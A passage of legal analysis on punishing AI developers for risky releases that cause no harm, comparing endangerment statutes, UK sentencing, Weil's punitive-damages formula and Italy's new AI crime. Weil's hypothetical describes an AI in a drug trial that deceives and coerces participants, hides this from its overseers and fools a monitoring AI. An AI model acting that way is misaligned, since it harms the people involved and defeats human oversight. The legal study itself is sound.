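For an AI release, the dissent is the better guide. Jurors need no expert in the bus case because they know what happens when a bus hits a lorry. They don't know how an untested AI system will behave, so without expert evidence they could not tell whether B's release was dangerous. *Scatena* is also a weaker precedent than the majority's language suggests, because the defendants had caused actual harm by polluting some 60 miles of river. The bus driver who hits nothing is much more like B, but he was only an illustration.

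The sentences for risking a catastrophe were light. Elmo Scatena got five years' probation and a $5,000 fine, and each son got a year's probation and a $2,500 fine. The penalties for breaking the state's Clean Streams Law and a regulation against dumping waste in mines were far heavier. Elmo was sentenced to between eleven and twenty-two months in prison and fined $195,000, and each son got four years' probation and a $127,500 fine. The prosecutors thus achieved more with specific rules, which did not require them to prove a risk of catastrophe.

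### New Jersey and Maine

Under New Jersey's version, given in Justia's *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (2024), a person who recklessly creates a risk of widespread injury or damage is guilty "even if no such injury or damage occurs". Widespread injury means serious injury to at least five people, and widespread damage means damage to five homes or to one building that would normally have held at least 25 people.

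This low threshold would help a prosecutor, who would only have to prove that B's leaders knowingly ran a substantial risk of seriously injuring five people, rather than of killing thousands. Injuring five is at least as likely, and probably much more likely. Under the model jury instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), jurors can also infer recklessness from what the defendant did, without a witness who heard the defendant admit to knowing about the danger.

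In New Jersey, recklessly causing widespread injury is a third-degree crime, and recklessly risking it is ordinarily a fourth-degree crime. WomensLaw's *Sentence of imprisonment for crime; ordinary terms; mandatory terms* lists prison terms of three to five years for the third degree and up to eighteen months for the fourth. But creating the risk by recklessly handling or storing hazardous materials is a third-degree crime. If the handling or storage also breaks a law meant to protect public health and safety, it is a second-degree crime, with a term of five to ten years.

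That last grade applies whether or not anyone gets hurt, because anyone who causes the injury has also created the risk. As a result, a warehouse owner who recklessly stores chemicals in breach of a safety rule and harms nobody faces a longer sentence than someone who recklessly injures five people by other means. Legislators who wanted to treat A and B alike could copy this provision and replace the hazardous materials with AI systems that by law need testing before release. A's leaders could still face a separate charge of manslaughter.

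Maine, by contrast, requires an actual disaster. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Amend the Maine Criminal Code to Address Terrorism*, in force since 2002, defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to ten or more people, or substantial damage to five or more structures. Recklessly causing one is a Class A crime, for which Maine allows up to thirty years. If nobody is hurt, the ordinary offence of reckless conduct carries less than one year. (There is a more serious version, but it requires an intent to intimidate the public or influence the government.)

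| Law | Recklessly causing widespread harm | Recklessly risking it without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Up to 5 years | Up to 1 year |
| Pennsylvania | Up to 10 years | Up to 7 years |
| New Jersey, ordinary rule | 3 to 5 years | Up to 18 months |
| New Jersey, reckless handling of hazardous materials | 3 to 5 years | 3 to 5 years |
| New Jersey, the same in breach of a safety law | 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years |
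| Maine | Up to 30 years | Less than 1 year, as reckless conduct |

Apart from Maine's last entry, these terms are for the catastrophe offences alone, and a prosecutor could add homicide charges wherever someone died. The table still shows no consistent discount for harmless recklessness, with reductions ranging from nothing to more than 95% among the four jurisdictions and model codes.

### Whether software is a "dangerous means"

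New Jersey's offence of risking widespread injury does not mention any particular means, so it can cover risks created with software. Pennsylvania law and the Model Penal Code require the defendant to have created the risk "in the employment of fire, explosives or other dangerous means" from a list that ends with any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage. Read literally, that last item covers a sufficiently dangerous AI system.

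*Commonwealth v. Karetny* (Castille, 2005) tested how far the list extends. The opinion recounts the evidence against two men who ran a nightclub and a banquet hall on a pier in Philadelphia. In 1995 engineers told them to rebuild the pier, but they refused because of the cost and soon stopped paying to have it monitored. On the morning of 18 May 2000 a marine contractor warned them that the pier would probably collapse between eight and nine that evening. Employees covered the cracks with steel plates and a rug, and the club opened. The pier fell at about eight o'clock, killing three women and injuring forty-three other people.

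The trial judge dismissed the charge of risking a catastrophe because he thought the owners had not done the kind of act the statute requires. An appeal court agreed, but Stevens dissented in *Commonwealth v. Karetny*. He pointed out that the school bus in *Scatena* was not on the statutory list either, so the list could not be exhaustive. He added that the owners had gone beyond neglecting a dangerous structure by inviting a crowd onto it for profit. The state's supreme court reinstated the charge in 2005.

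Stevens's reasoning applies well to B. A company that keeps a dangerous system on its own servers is like the owner of a crumbling pier that is closed to the public, and a company that sells public access to the system is like an owner who opens the pier. The pier owners' own engineers had also warned them for years, and a prosecutor would hope to find similar warnings in an AI company's files. Although three people had died in *Karetny*, the owners concentrated on getting rid of the catastrophe charge and a related conspiracy charge, apparently because Pennsylvania's unusual grading made these more serious than involuntary manslaughter.

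B's lawyers would reply that courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things like those before them. Fire, floods and poison gas are physical forces and substances, and software is neither. The drafters' comment on the Model Penal Code, which Flaherty quoted in *Scatena*, calls fire the prototype of forces that ordinary people know they must handle with special caution. It is at least debatable whether ordinary people know this about AI. But the same comment says that modern technology had alerted the drafters to the danger of radioactive material, so they plainly expected new hazards.

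A defendant might also complain that such open-ended wording gives no fair warning. In the case of a factory worker who spilled flammable solvent and then dropped a match on it, despite repeated warnings about matches, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1978) noted that it had already rejected the argument that the offence was unconstitutionally vague. The worker could hardly claim that he didn't know the danger of fire, but the argument would be stronger for the first AI developer to face the charge.

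If the system could have helped someone release poison gas, for example, a prosecutor could try to avoid the problem by arguing that the catastrophe would have come from a means on the list. But the developer did not itself employ any gas, and the person who released it would have made a separate choice. This argument looks weaker than the argument that the AI system is itself a dangerous means.

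Maine's list is harder to extend to AI. It ends with a catch-all for similar forces or substances that threaten human life and are hard to contain. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would be hard to contain, but a court would still have to classify it as a force. The list also includes viruses, but only alongside bacteria and other biological agents, so a computer virus would not qualify.

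### Knowing endangerment

Environmental law has gone further in punishing danger by itself, at least where the danger results from breaking a rule. Two American statutes, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which governs hazardous waste, and the Clean Water Act, contain an offence called "knowing endangerment". It applies to anyone who knowingly breaks certain rules while knowing that this puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is fifteen years in prison, or a fine of $1 million for a company. Under the Clean Water Act, a first knowing violation without such danger carries up to three years, so endangering someone multiplies the maximum prison term by five. The maximum stays at fifteen years even if someone dies.

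Under the waste statute, a person knows about the danger if they believe their conduct is substantially certain to put someone in danger of death. They do not have to believe that anyone will die, as they would for a knowing killing under the Model Penal Code.

A prosecutor would have difficulty proving that the danger was "imminent". Courts have approved jury instructions that define an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury unless someone remedies it. A 1% chance of disaster probably does not meet that definition, even if the disaster would kill thousands of people. Legislators who adapted the offence to AI would need to lower the required likelihood for the gravest harms.

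In practice, prosecutors have tended to use the offence of knowing endangerment when somebody was hurt. The best-known defendant is Allan Elias, who sent workers in Idaho into a tank containing cyanide waste without proper safety equipment. One of them, Scott Dominguez, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. In 2000, a judge sentenced Elias to seventeen years in prison for knowing endangerment and other crimes. The statute would have allowed a prosecution even if Dominguez had been unharmed, but probably no one would have heard about the danger.

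The Clean Air Act also has a lesser crime of *negligent* endangerment, punishable by up to one year in prison, for people who negligently release hazardous pollutants into the air and so negligently put someone in imminent danger. Robinson suggested that a code might include such a crime. A prosecutor would want it for developer C, whose leaders never read their alarming test results.

A fine of $1 million would be too small to matter to a large AI company. Another federal statute allows a court to fine an offender up to twice the gain from an offence, as the Model Penal Code does, or up to twice the loss. A fine based on loss would again depend on the harm the offence caused.

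### British fines for workplace risks

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public from risks created by the business, as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer that exposes people to such a risk commits a crime even if no one is hurt, unless it can prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Prosecutors do not have to prove what the company knew. The higher courts can impose an unlimited fine.

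In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London, where the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease had been found in a cooling system. The court held that a risk means a possibility of danger, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria or even that the bacteria had reached the street. Later decisions excluded trivial and fanciful risks, but an AI developer that had itself estimated a 1% chance of mass death would have trouble calling that risk fanciful.

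Under the sentencing guideline that took effect in England and Wales in 2016, a judge setting a fine for such a risk first rates the company's culpability, from low to very high. The judge then puts the risk in one of four harm categories, based on how serious the possible harm was and how likely it was. A high likelihood of death belongs in category 1, a medium one in category 2 and a low one in category 3. The judge then considers a higher category, or a substantially higher fine within the same one, if the offence exposed a number of people to the risk or was a significant cause of actual harm.

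For a company with a turnover of at least £50 million and very high culpability, the starting points are £4 million in category 1, £2 million in category 2 and £1 million in category 3. B's release carried a low likelihood of death, so its fine would start in category 3, at £1 million. Because the release exposed so many people, the judge could move it up to category 2 and start at £2 million. A exposed the same number of people and killed some of them, which gives the judge a second reason to increase its fine. But the guideline does not require a second step up, so the two fines could be quite close.

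The choice of charge would make the largest difference. Prosecutors could also charge A with corporate manslaughter, for which the fine for a large company starts at £7.5 million in the worst cases. The guideline doesn't distinguish a risk to twenty factory workers from a risk to a country, though judges may go above the usual ranges for companies whose turnover greatly exceeds £50 million.

### False safety information about self-driving cars

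The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies directly to the makers of an AI product. Companies seeking permission for self-driving cars in Great Britain must give the government safety information. Supplying false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholding it, is a crime even if no car crashes. If someone then dies or is seriously injured in a connected incident, the company may be guilty of an aggravated offence, which carries a longer maximum prison term for the individuals responsible.

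The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose recommendations led to the Act, wanted the heavier offence to apply only when the false information concerned the kind of incident that later occurred. If a company lied about how its cars detect cyclists, and a death then resulted from brake failure, the company would not be guilty of the heavier offence. This makes the discount somewhat easier to defend, since the death has to be connected to the lie. But two equally dishonest companies could still face different maximum penalties because a cyclist crossed the road in front of only one of their cars.

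An offence of this kind would cover A and B if they had falsely told a regulator that they had run the tests. The prosecutor would have to prove that they lied and that the lie was relevant to safety, which is far easier than proving how likely a catastrophe was. But a company that admitted skipping the tests would not be guilty, so the offence is useful only alongside a duty to run tests or report on them.

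### Postericide and ecocide

National laws are poorly suited to risks that cross borders, and two proposed international crimes would require no harm. *Endangering Humanity* (2017), by the political theorist Catriona McKinnon, proposes one of them, "postericide", which a person would commit by intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction or near-extinction of humanity. McKinnon was thinking mainly of climate change, but the definition would also cover an AI developer.

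No court would survive human extinction, so judges sentencing someone for risking it would have no completed crime to compare the offense with.

One objection to postericide is that hardly anyone's conduct endangers humanity by itself. An oil company's emissions matter only in combination with everyone else's, so it is hard to say that its executives' decisions were fit to cause extinction. The objection is serious for climate change but weaker for AI, where a single release might be enough. It would be stronger for AI if the danger came from a race among several companies, each of which could say that the others would have built the system anyway.

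The word "fit" is also a problem, because almost any powerful technology could conceivably contribute to extinction and the definition sets no minimum probability. Judges could ask whether the risk was justified, as they do for recklessness, but they would have to weigh humanity's survival against the promised benefits of a technology on which experts disagree. A defendant could fairly object that nobody had said beforehand which risks were criminal.

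The better-known proposal is ecocide. In 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers, convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation and led by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow, drafted a definition for the International Criminal Court. It covers unlawful or wanton acts committed by someone who knows there is "a substantial likelihood of severe and either widespread or long-term damage" to the environment. The panel explained that it deliberately wrote a crime of endangerment, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that the damage occurred.

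Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, objected that the definition protects the environment less than its name suggests. An otherwise lawful act is "wanton" only if the expected damage would be clearly excessive compared with the social and economic benefits. He said this puts human interests first and lets people destroy nature if they gain enough by it. Supporters can answer that without a test like this, building a useful dam might be an international crime. AI companies would welcome the test, because they usually justify accepting risk by promising large benefits.

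B would probably not be guilty of ecocide in any case. A 1% chance is hardly a substantial likelihood, and a disaster that killed people without damaging the environment would fall outside the definition. Because the proposal emphasizes what the defendant knew, it is more useful as a model for a separate crime than as a law to apply to AI.

In September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. Even if other members agree, the Court can try only individuals, not companies, and neither the United States nor China is a member. Whether harm occurred could also affect the sentence, since the Court's rules require judges to consider the extent of the damage caused. Someone who committed ecocide without harming anything could therefore receive a shorter sentence than someone who poisoned a river, although both would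 be guilty of the same crime.

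## Punitive damages for harm that could have happened

American civil courts can punish a company for harm that never happened, as long as its conduct did harm someone. They use punitive damages, which a jury adds to the victim's compensation. The Supreme Court has let juries consider how much worse the harm could have been. Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro Law, wants to build on this to make AI developers pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause.

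### A gun, a crowd and a pair of glasses

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), arose from an attempted swindle. The oil company TXO had agreed to pay Alliance 22% of the revenue from oil and gas under a tract of land in West Virginia, and then tried to get better terms. It paid a coal company $6,000 for any rights it might have to the oil and gas, knowing that the coal company had none, and went to court to cast doubt on Alliance's title. The scheme failed, and Alliance lost only the $19,000 it had spent on its defence. The jury awarded Alliance that sum and $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much.

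The Supreme Court let the award stand. Justice Stevens, writing for three of the nine justices, compared the $10 million with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked, which Alliance put at between $5 million and $8.3 million. He did not think the award excessive even if the true figure was only $1 million. He quoted an example from West Virginia's highest court, in which a man fires wildly into a crowd and by chance breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could award $10 for the glasses and thousands of dollars to teach the man to be careful.

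TXO's scheme resembles a failed attempt, since the company meant to take Alliance's money. The man with the gun is more like B, because he may not have wanted to hit anyone. But he did break the glasses, which gave a jury a loss to compensate. West Virginia's court had ruled that a jury must award some compensation before it can award punitive damages, and B's release caused nobody a loss.

Justice Kennedy agreed that the award could stand, but he relied on TXO's malice rather than the potential harm. He thought the jury had heard no evidence or argument about that harm. On his view, a plaintiff suing an AI developer would have to present evidence that a catastrophe could have happened.

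### How later cases narrowed the rule

Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, discovered that BMW had sold him a car as new after repainting it for about $600. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, and Alabama's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that even the reduced award was "grossly excessive" and violated the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which protects people from arbitrary loss of their property. The majority told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual and potential harm, and what civil or criminal penalties the law sets for similar misconduct. It accepted that likely harm counts, and on that basis calculated that the ratio of punitive damages to harm in *TXO* had been no more than ten to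 one. The ratio in Gore's case was 500 to one, and nobody suggested that the new paint threatened any further harm.

The comparison with other penalties could hurt anyone who sues a reckless AI developer. The majority said that judges should defer substantially to legislators' choice of penalties, and Alabama's maximum civil penalty for deceptive trade practices was $2,000. Most legislators set low penalties for recklessness that kills nobody, so the outcome discount in criminal law could hold down punitive damages too.

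The U.S. Supreme Court went further in 2003, in *State Farm Mut Auto Ins Co v Campbell*. State Farm had refused to settle a claim against Curtis Campbell, a driver it insured, for his $50,000 policy limit, and had assured him and his wife that their assets were safe. When a jury found him liable for more than three times that amount, State Farm told the couple to put a for-sale sign on their house. The couple sued State Farm and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court rejected the punitive award. According to FindLaw's summary, it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process. It made an exception for particularly egregious acts that cause only a small economic loss, which would cover the broken glasses. The justices also worried that punitive damages serve the same purposes as criminal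 penalties without giving defendants the protections of a criminal trial.

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an award to the widow of Jesse Williams, a smoker whom Philip Morris had deceived into thinking that cigarettes were safe. Her lawyer had asked the jury to think about how many other smokers like him there had been in Oregon, and the jury awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, because the defendant cannot answer their claims, for example by showing that some of them knew smoking was dangerous. The majority added that when a court compares a punitive award with potential harm, it should count only the potential harm to the plaintiff. Jurors may still treat conduct as more reprehensible because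 it put many people at risk, and a lawyer may argue that conduct posed a grave risk to the public even if it hurt only the plaintiff.

Stevens, who had written the main opinion in *TXO*, dissented. He thought that jurors who raise an award because harm to others made the conduct more reprehensible are plainly punishing the defendant for that harm. He saw punitive damages as a sanction for the public harm that someone has "caused or threatened", much like a criminal fine.

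| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Approximate ratio | Result in the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO* | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| *BMW* | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Rejected as excessive |
| *State Farm* | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Rejected as excessive |
| *Philip Morris* | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Returned to Oregon's courts without a ruling on the amount |

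Under these rules, the owner of the broken glasses can point out that the bullet might have killed him, but the danger to everyone else in the crowd is relevant only to how badly the gunman behaved. An AI catastrophe would fall almost entirely on people outside the lawsuit.

### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes to "pull forward" the liability for uninsurable disasters into lawsuits over smaller accidents. If an AI system causes harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, its developer would also pay for the risk of that catastrophe.

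*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the humans in charge and fools a second AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants fall ill and sue. This shows that the system does not do what its makers want, but a system with more ambitious goals might have kept this hidden until it could do much more damage.

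The court would set the damages as follows:

1. It awards each participant compensation for their injuries. Weil supposes $100,000 each, or $10 million in total.
2. It estimates the uninsurable risk that the developer took. Weil supposes a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, so the expected harm is $2 billion.
3. It divides the $2 billion among the participants in proportion to their injuries, which gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages.
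4. It raises or lowers each share according to how far the precautions that would have prevented that injury would also have prevented the catastrophe.

In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he combines the last three steps in a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from uninsurable risks, here $2 billion. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *CT* is the total harm the developer could be made to compensate. *EP* is an elasticity, which measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity for all the injuries.

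Suppose the system's deception injured only fifty of the participants and an ordinary dosing error injured the rest. Preventing deception would also have made a catastrophe much less likely, so the elasticity is 1 for those injuries and 0.2 for the ones caused by the dosing error. The average is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33.3 million and each victim of the dosing error about $6.7 million, for the same total of $2 billion. The weighting is meant to keep developers from putting all their effort into safety measures that prevent small accidents but don't reduce the catastrophic risk.

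Courts would also need to decide which risks are uninsurable. Weil said in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that the largest insurance policies currently cover about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold for uninsurability and raise it for any developer that could show it had more coverage.

### Developer D

Suppose a fourth developer, D, released the drug-trial system. B's leaders were just as reckless in releasing a different system with the same 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, but that system never hurt anyone. D pays $2 billion for the risk of catastrophe, while B pays nothing.

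D should compensate the people it injured, but the $2 billion is for a catastrophe that both developers risked and neither caused. Critics of the outcome discount will object that D pays the $2 billion only because it was unlucky. Defenders of the discount cannot easily justify the difference either, because they think people deserve more punishment for the harm they cause, and D caused only $10 million of harm. The arguments for punishing A more than B therefore do not support charging D so much more than the other developer.

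Weil could answer that he is trying to give developers the right incentives, not what they deserve. He wants a developer who takes a risk to expect to pay for it. On this view the scheme is a lottery, like Lewis's, in which every reckless developer has some chance of paying.

Whether the incentive is large enough depends on how courts measure *CT*. If only one in ten such releases leads to an accident like D's, and the unlucky developer pays $2 billion, then each developer expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it took. To make developers expect to pay the full $2 billion, courts would have to charge D $20 billion. Weil's formula gives $20 billion if *CT* is the compensable harm expected before the release, which is how he defines it. But he also says that estimating *CT* only requires finding out how much harm the system actually did, which gives $2 billion. Charging D $20 billion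 corrects the incentive but makes the gap between B and D ten times as wide.

The odds in Weil's lottery may also fail to match the danger. In Lewis's version, an offender who creates more danger is more likely to receive the severe sentence. In Weil's, a clumsy system that misbehaves openly is likely to cause a small accident and cost its developer billions, while a more dangerous system that hides its misbehaviour may never cause one.

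A lottery is also unnecessary, since the state could charge B and D the same amount. Weil would wait for an accident because it gives the court information about the system that nobody had beforehand, which is a real advantage. But if a leaked memo provided equally good evidence about B's system, B would still owe nothing under the proposal, because nobody could sue.

On its own, then, the proposal moves the arbitrariness elsewhere, but compulsory insurance would remove much of it. Weil suggests that legislators require developers to carry more liability insurance the more dangerous their systems could be. If insurers judged B and D to be equally risky, both would pay the same premium before release, and the accident would decide only which insurer had to pay. With a one-in-ten chance of a $20 billion award, the premium would be about $2 billion plus the insurer's costs. However, $20 billion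 is twice the largest policies Weil mentions. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change that rule.

### Due process

The drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation, far above a single-digit ratio. Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that such an award would be unprecedented and might violate due process. Weil concedes that judges are reluctant to allow high multiples, but replies that some precedents support them and that his proposal fits the usual reason for punitive damages, which is that compensation alone would deter too little.

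*TXO* helps Weil, but *Philip Morris* probably hurts him more. Suppose the trillion-dollar catastrophe would have killed 100,000 Americans at random, with each life valued at $10 million, roughly the figure that Filan says American regulators use. A participant's own share of the 0.2% risk is then about $6 of expected harm. A participant would have a stronger argument that the drug itself might have killed them, because a possible loss of $10 million makes a $20 million award look modest. But that award would reflect the danger of the drug rather than the danger of the catastrophe.

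A jury could still find D's conduct especially reprehensible because D was reckless towards the public. If that raised the award to nine times the compensation, the participants would share $90 million, which is less than 5% of the $2 billion.

Weil also argues that state courts or legislators could drop the requirement that a defendant acted with malice or recklessness. That requirement would otherwise protect developer C, whose leaders never read their alarming test results. A statute would also give developers fair notice of how much they might have to pay, which was one of the Court's concerns in *BMW*, but no statute can override the Due Process Clause. Legislators could more easily deal with the oddity of paying someone an extra $20 million for a $100,000 injury, and Weil discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

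### Putting a number on the risk

To estimate *N*, Weil would have experts test the system for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system was capable of taking it, and another would estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum, since the tests may miss others. Experts could use the accident to decide which routes to examine, but they should not raise their estimates because it happened, since the developer did not know about it when it released the system. Jurors may find it hard to set the accident aside in this way, because hindsight strongly affects judgments of risk.

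Trout expects courts' risk estimates to be improvised, to vary widely and to leave out much of the available information. Developers would then learn little from an award about which dangers to reduce, and might prefer to spend their money on lawyers. Weil answers that regulators must estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, before the system has failed. He also told Filan that rough estimates are good enough as long as juries do not consistently err in one direction, because developers care about what they expect to pay.

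That last reply works only if developers can afford the highest awards. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets takes a risk that warrants $4 billion in damages, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $7 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can pay only $5 billion of the higher one, so it pays $3 billion on average.

Punitive damages for the largest risks would exceed developers' assets even if the risks were estimated without error. For a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would set damages at a millionth of the value of what humanity would lose. If only people alive today are counted, at $10 million each, that is $80 billion. For a one-in-ten-thousand chance, it is $8 trillion, which no company could pay.

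Trout would instead have developers pay the government a fee for each large training run. Officials would base the fee on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, and use a payment rule designed to reward honest answers. B and D would pay the same fee if the experts thought their systems equally dangerous, which would treat them more fairly than Weil's proposal does. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk is practical, because one developer's contribution to the danger is much harder to measure than a ton of carbon dioxide. But the punitive damages he proposes depend on much the same estimate, though a jury would at least have seen how the system failed.

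### Catastrophes without warning

Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his proposal does not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce a smaller accident first. Developers who are confident that no such accident will happen can risk a catastrophe without expecting to pay for it. Weil sees no strong reason to think this is likely, while Trout suspects that accidents closely related to catastrophic risks may be hard to find.

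Weil's proposal gives developers a reason to eliminate small compensable accidents, even if they are common now. Its weighting discourages a developer from merely reducing these accidents while leaving the larger danger alone, because the developer would still owe the same punitive damages. But Weil acknowledges an exception: a developer that prevents every compensable accident would face no plaintiffs and pay nothing, however large the remaining risk.

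Compulsory insurance would not solve this problem. An insurer bases its premium on what it expects to pay out. If it expects no small accidents, and the policy would cover only a tiny part of a catastrophe, it can insure a dangerous developer cheaply. B could then have bought such a policy, released its system and never faced a claim.

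## AI laws and bills compared by whether harm must occur

Courts cannot award punitive damages against B, because its release injured nobody who could sue. Legislators can address this by creating a crime or a civil penalty for AI developers, and by late 2026 several had tried. Their laws and bills differ most in what must happen before the state may punish anyone. Some require a harmful result. Italy's new crime requires a concrete danger, meaning the prosecutor must prove that particular people or interests were endangered in the case at hand. American laws on the most powerful AI models mostly penalize forbidden conduct, such as failing to publish a safety plan, whether or not it causes harm or danger.

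### Offences that require a result

Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after a shooting. Prosecutors could charge a company in such a case as an accomplice. Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, if someone at least attempts it. The prosecutor would also have to show that somebody at the company meant to help, and a chatbot's answers to a gunman are poor evidence of that. B's system has not helped anyone commit a crime, so B is not an accomplice.

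Darryl Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) proposes a corporate offence that requires no proof of intent. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Purely internal use would count as deployment. The court would then convict unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

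Slabe adapts this from the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, created in 2023. A large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits a fraud intended to benefit it, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. He puts the burden of proof on the company because it has the evidence.

He argues that a new offence is necessary because existing rules on corporate crime require a guilty person. American courts hold a corporation responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. English courts hold it responsible for crimes a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. If an AI agent breaks into a computer and no human intended it, neither rule applies. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes that courts treat the AI's conduct as the company's own and infer the company's state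 of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove, and that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. The first AI catastrophe might also happen without a pattern of earlier harm.

Under Slabe's offence, A would have to defend its safeguards in court but B, with the same safeguards, would not, so the outcome discount is 100%.

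His reasons for the offence do not explain why the discount should be so large. He says the company answers for its own failure to prevent harm, and he calls the crime in substance one of negligence with the burden of proof reversed. But B's precautions were as poor as A's. Two of his own precedents also do not require harm. In English law, a fraud can be complete even if nobody loses money. Congress has made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, the failure central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

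A better argument for the threshold is that it makes the reversed burden of proof fair. Defendants do not normally have to prove their innocence, but when a system has seriously hurt people, something has probably gone wrong, and it is reasonable to ask the company to explain. Without the threshold, a prosecutor could pick any release and demand that the company justify it. Legislators who wanted to reach B could drop the threshold and make the prosecutor prove that the precautions were inadequate.

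Slabe opposes convicting companies of serious crimes without proof of fault, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. But he accepts penalties without fault for regulatory breaches, such as releasing a system without a required audit. He could therefore support penalizing B for skipping the tests if a statute required them.

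### Italy's crime of endangering people with AI

On 4 August 2026 the Italian government approved a decree that adds article 437-bis to the Penal Code. The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft that the government sent to parliament in June, explains that the new crime applies to people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use a "high-risk" AI system. They are guilty if they intentionally omit technical safeguards or human oversight suited to preventing malfunctions or tampering, and a concrete danger results. The sentence depends on who was in danger. A separate provision sets higher penalties for outsiders who tamper with a system.

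The table sets these terms beside older crimes in the Italian code.

| Italian crime | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Leaving out AI safeguards, with danger to individuals | 1 to 5 years |
| Leaving out AI safeguards, with danger to the public or state security | 2 to 8 years |
| Tampering with an AI system, with danger to individuals | 2 to 6 years |
| Tampering with an AI system, with danger to the public or state security | 3 to 10 years |
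| Leaving out workplace safety devices | 6 months to 5 years |
| Leaving out workplace safety devices, if a disaster or injury follows | 3 to 10 years |
| Negligent homicide | 6 months to 5 years |
| Negligent homicide in breach of workplace safety rules | 2 to 7 years |
| Negligently killing several people | Up to 15 years |

A developer who endangers the public but hurts nobody can therefore face a longer sentence than someone who negligently kills one person. Part of that difference reflects intent, since the developer left out the safeguards deliberately. But the decree also covers gross negligence, for which it reduces the sentence by a sixth to a third. The eight-year maximum then falls to between 5 years 4 months and 6 years 8 months, which is still longer than the ordinary maximum for negligent homicide. If the negligence kills many people, negligent homicide carries the longer sentence.

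The rule on gross negligence matters most for developer C, whose leaders never read their test results. Unlike prosecutors under the Model Penal Code, Italian prosecutors could charge those leaders if the system was high-risk and a court found that their negligence was gross.

The explanatory report describes no higher penalty if the danger turns into a disaster. The drafters placed the new crime directly after article 437, which punishes leaving out workplace safety devices, and remarked on how similar the two crimes are. Article 437 doubles the maximum penalty when a disaster or injury follows, but the drafters seem not to have copied that increase. Prosecutors could still add homicide charges against A, so A's leaders would probably serve longer than B's.

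For a company, the fine is 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A quota is worth between about €258 and €1,549, depending on the company's finances, so the fine ranges from about €155,000 to €1.55 million. The drafters used the fines for workplace deaths and serious injuries as their benchmark. In ordinary cases of workplace death, the fine is 250 to 500 quotas, so here too a company can be fined more for creating a danger with AI than for causing a death. Courts can also suspend a company's licences or bar it from public contracts, subsidies and advertising, but the drafters deliberately left out a complete ban on doing business.

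Rinaldini points out in *Intelligenza artificiale* that a company can be liable under Italian law even if nobody identifies the individual offender. That partly answers Sachoulidou's worry about tracing an AI failure to one person's mistake.

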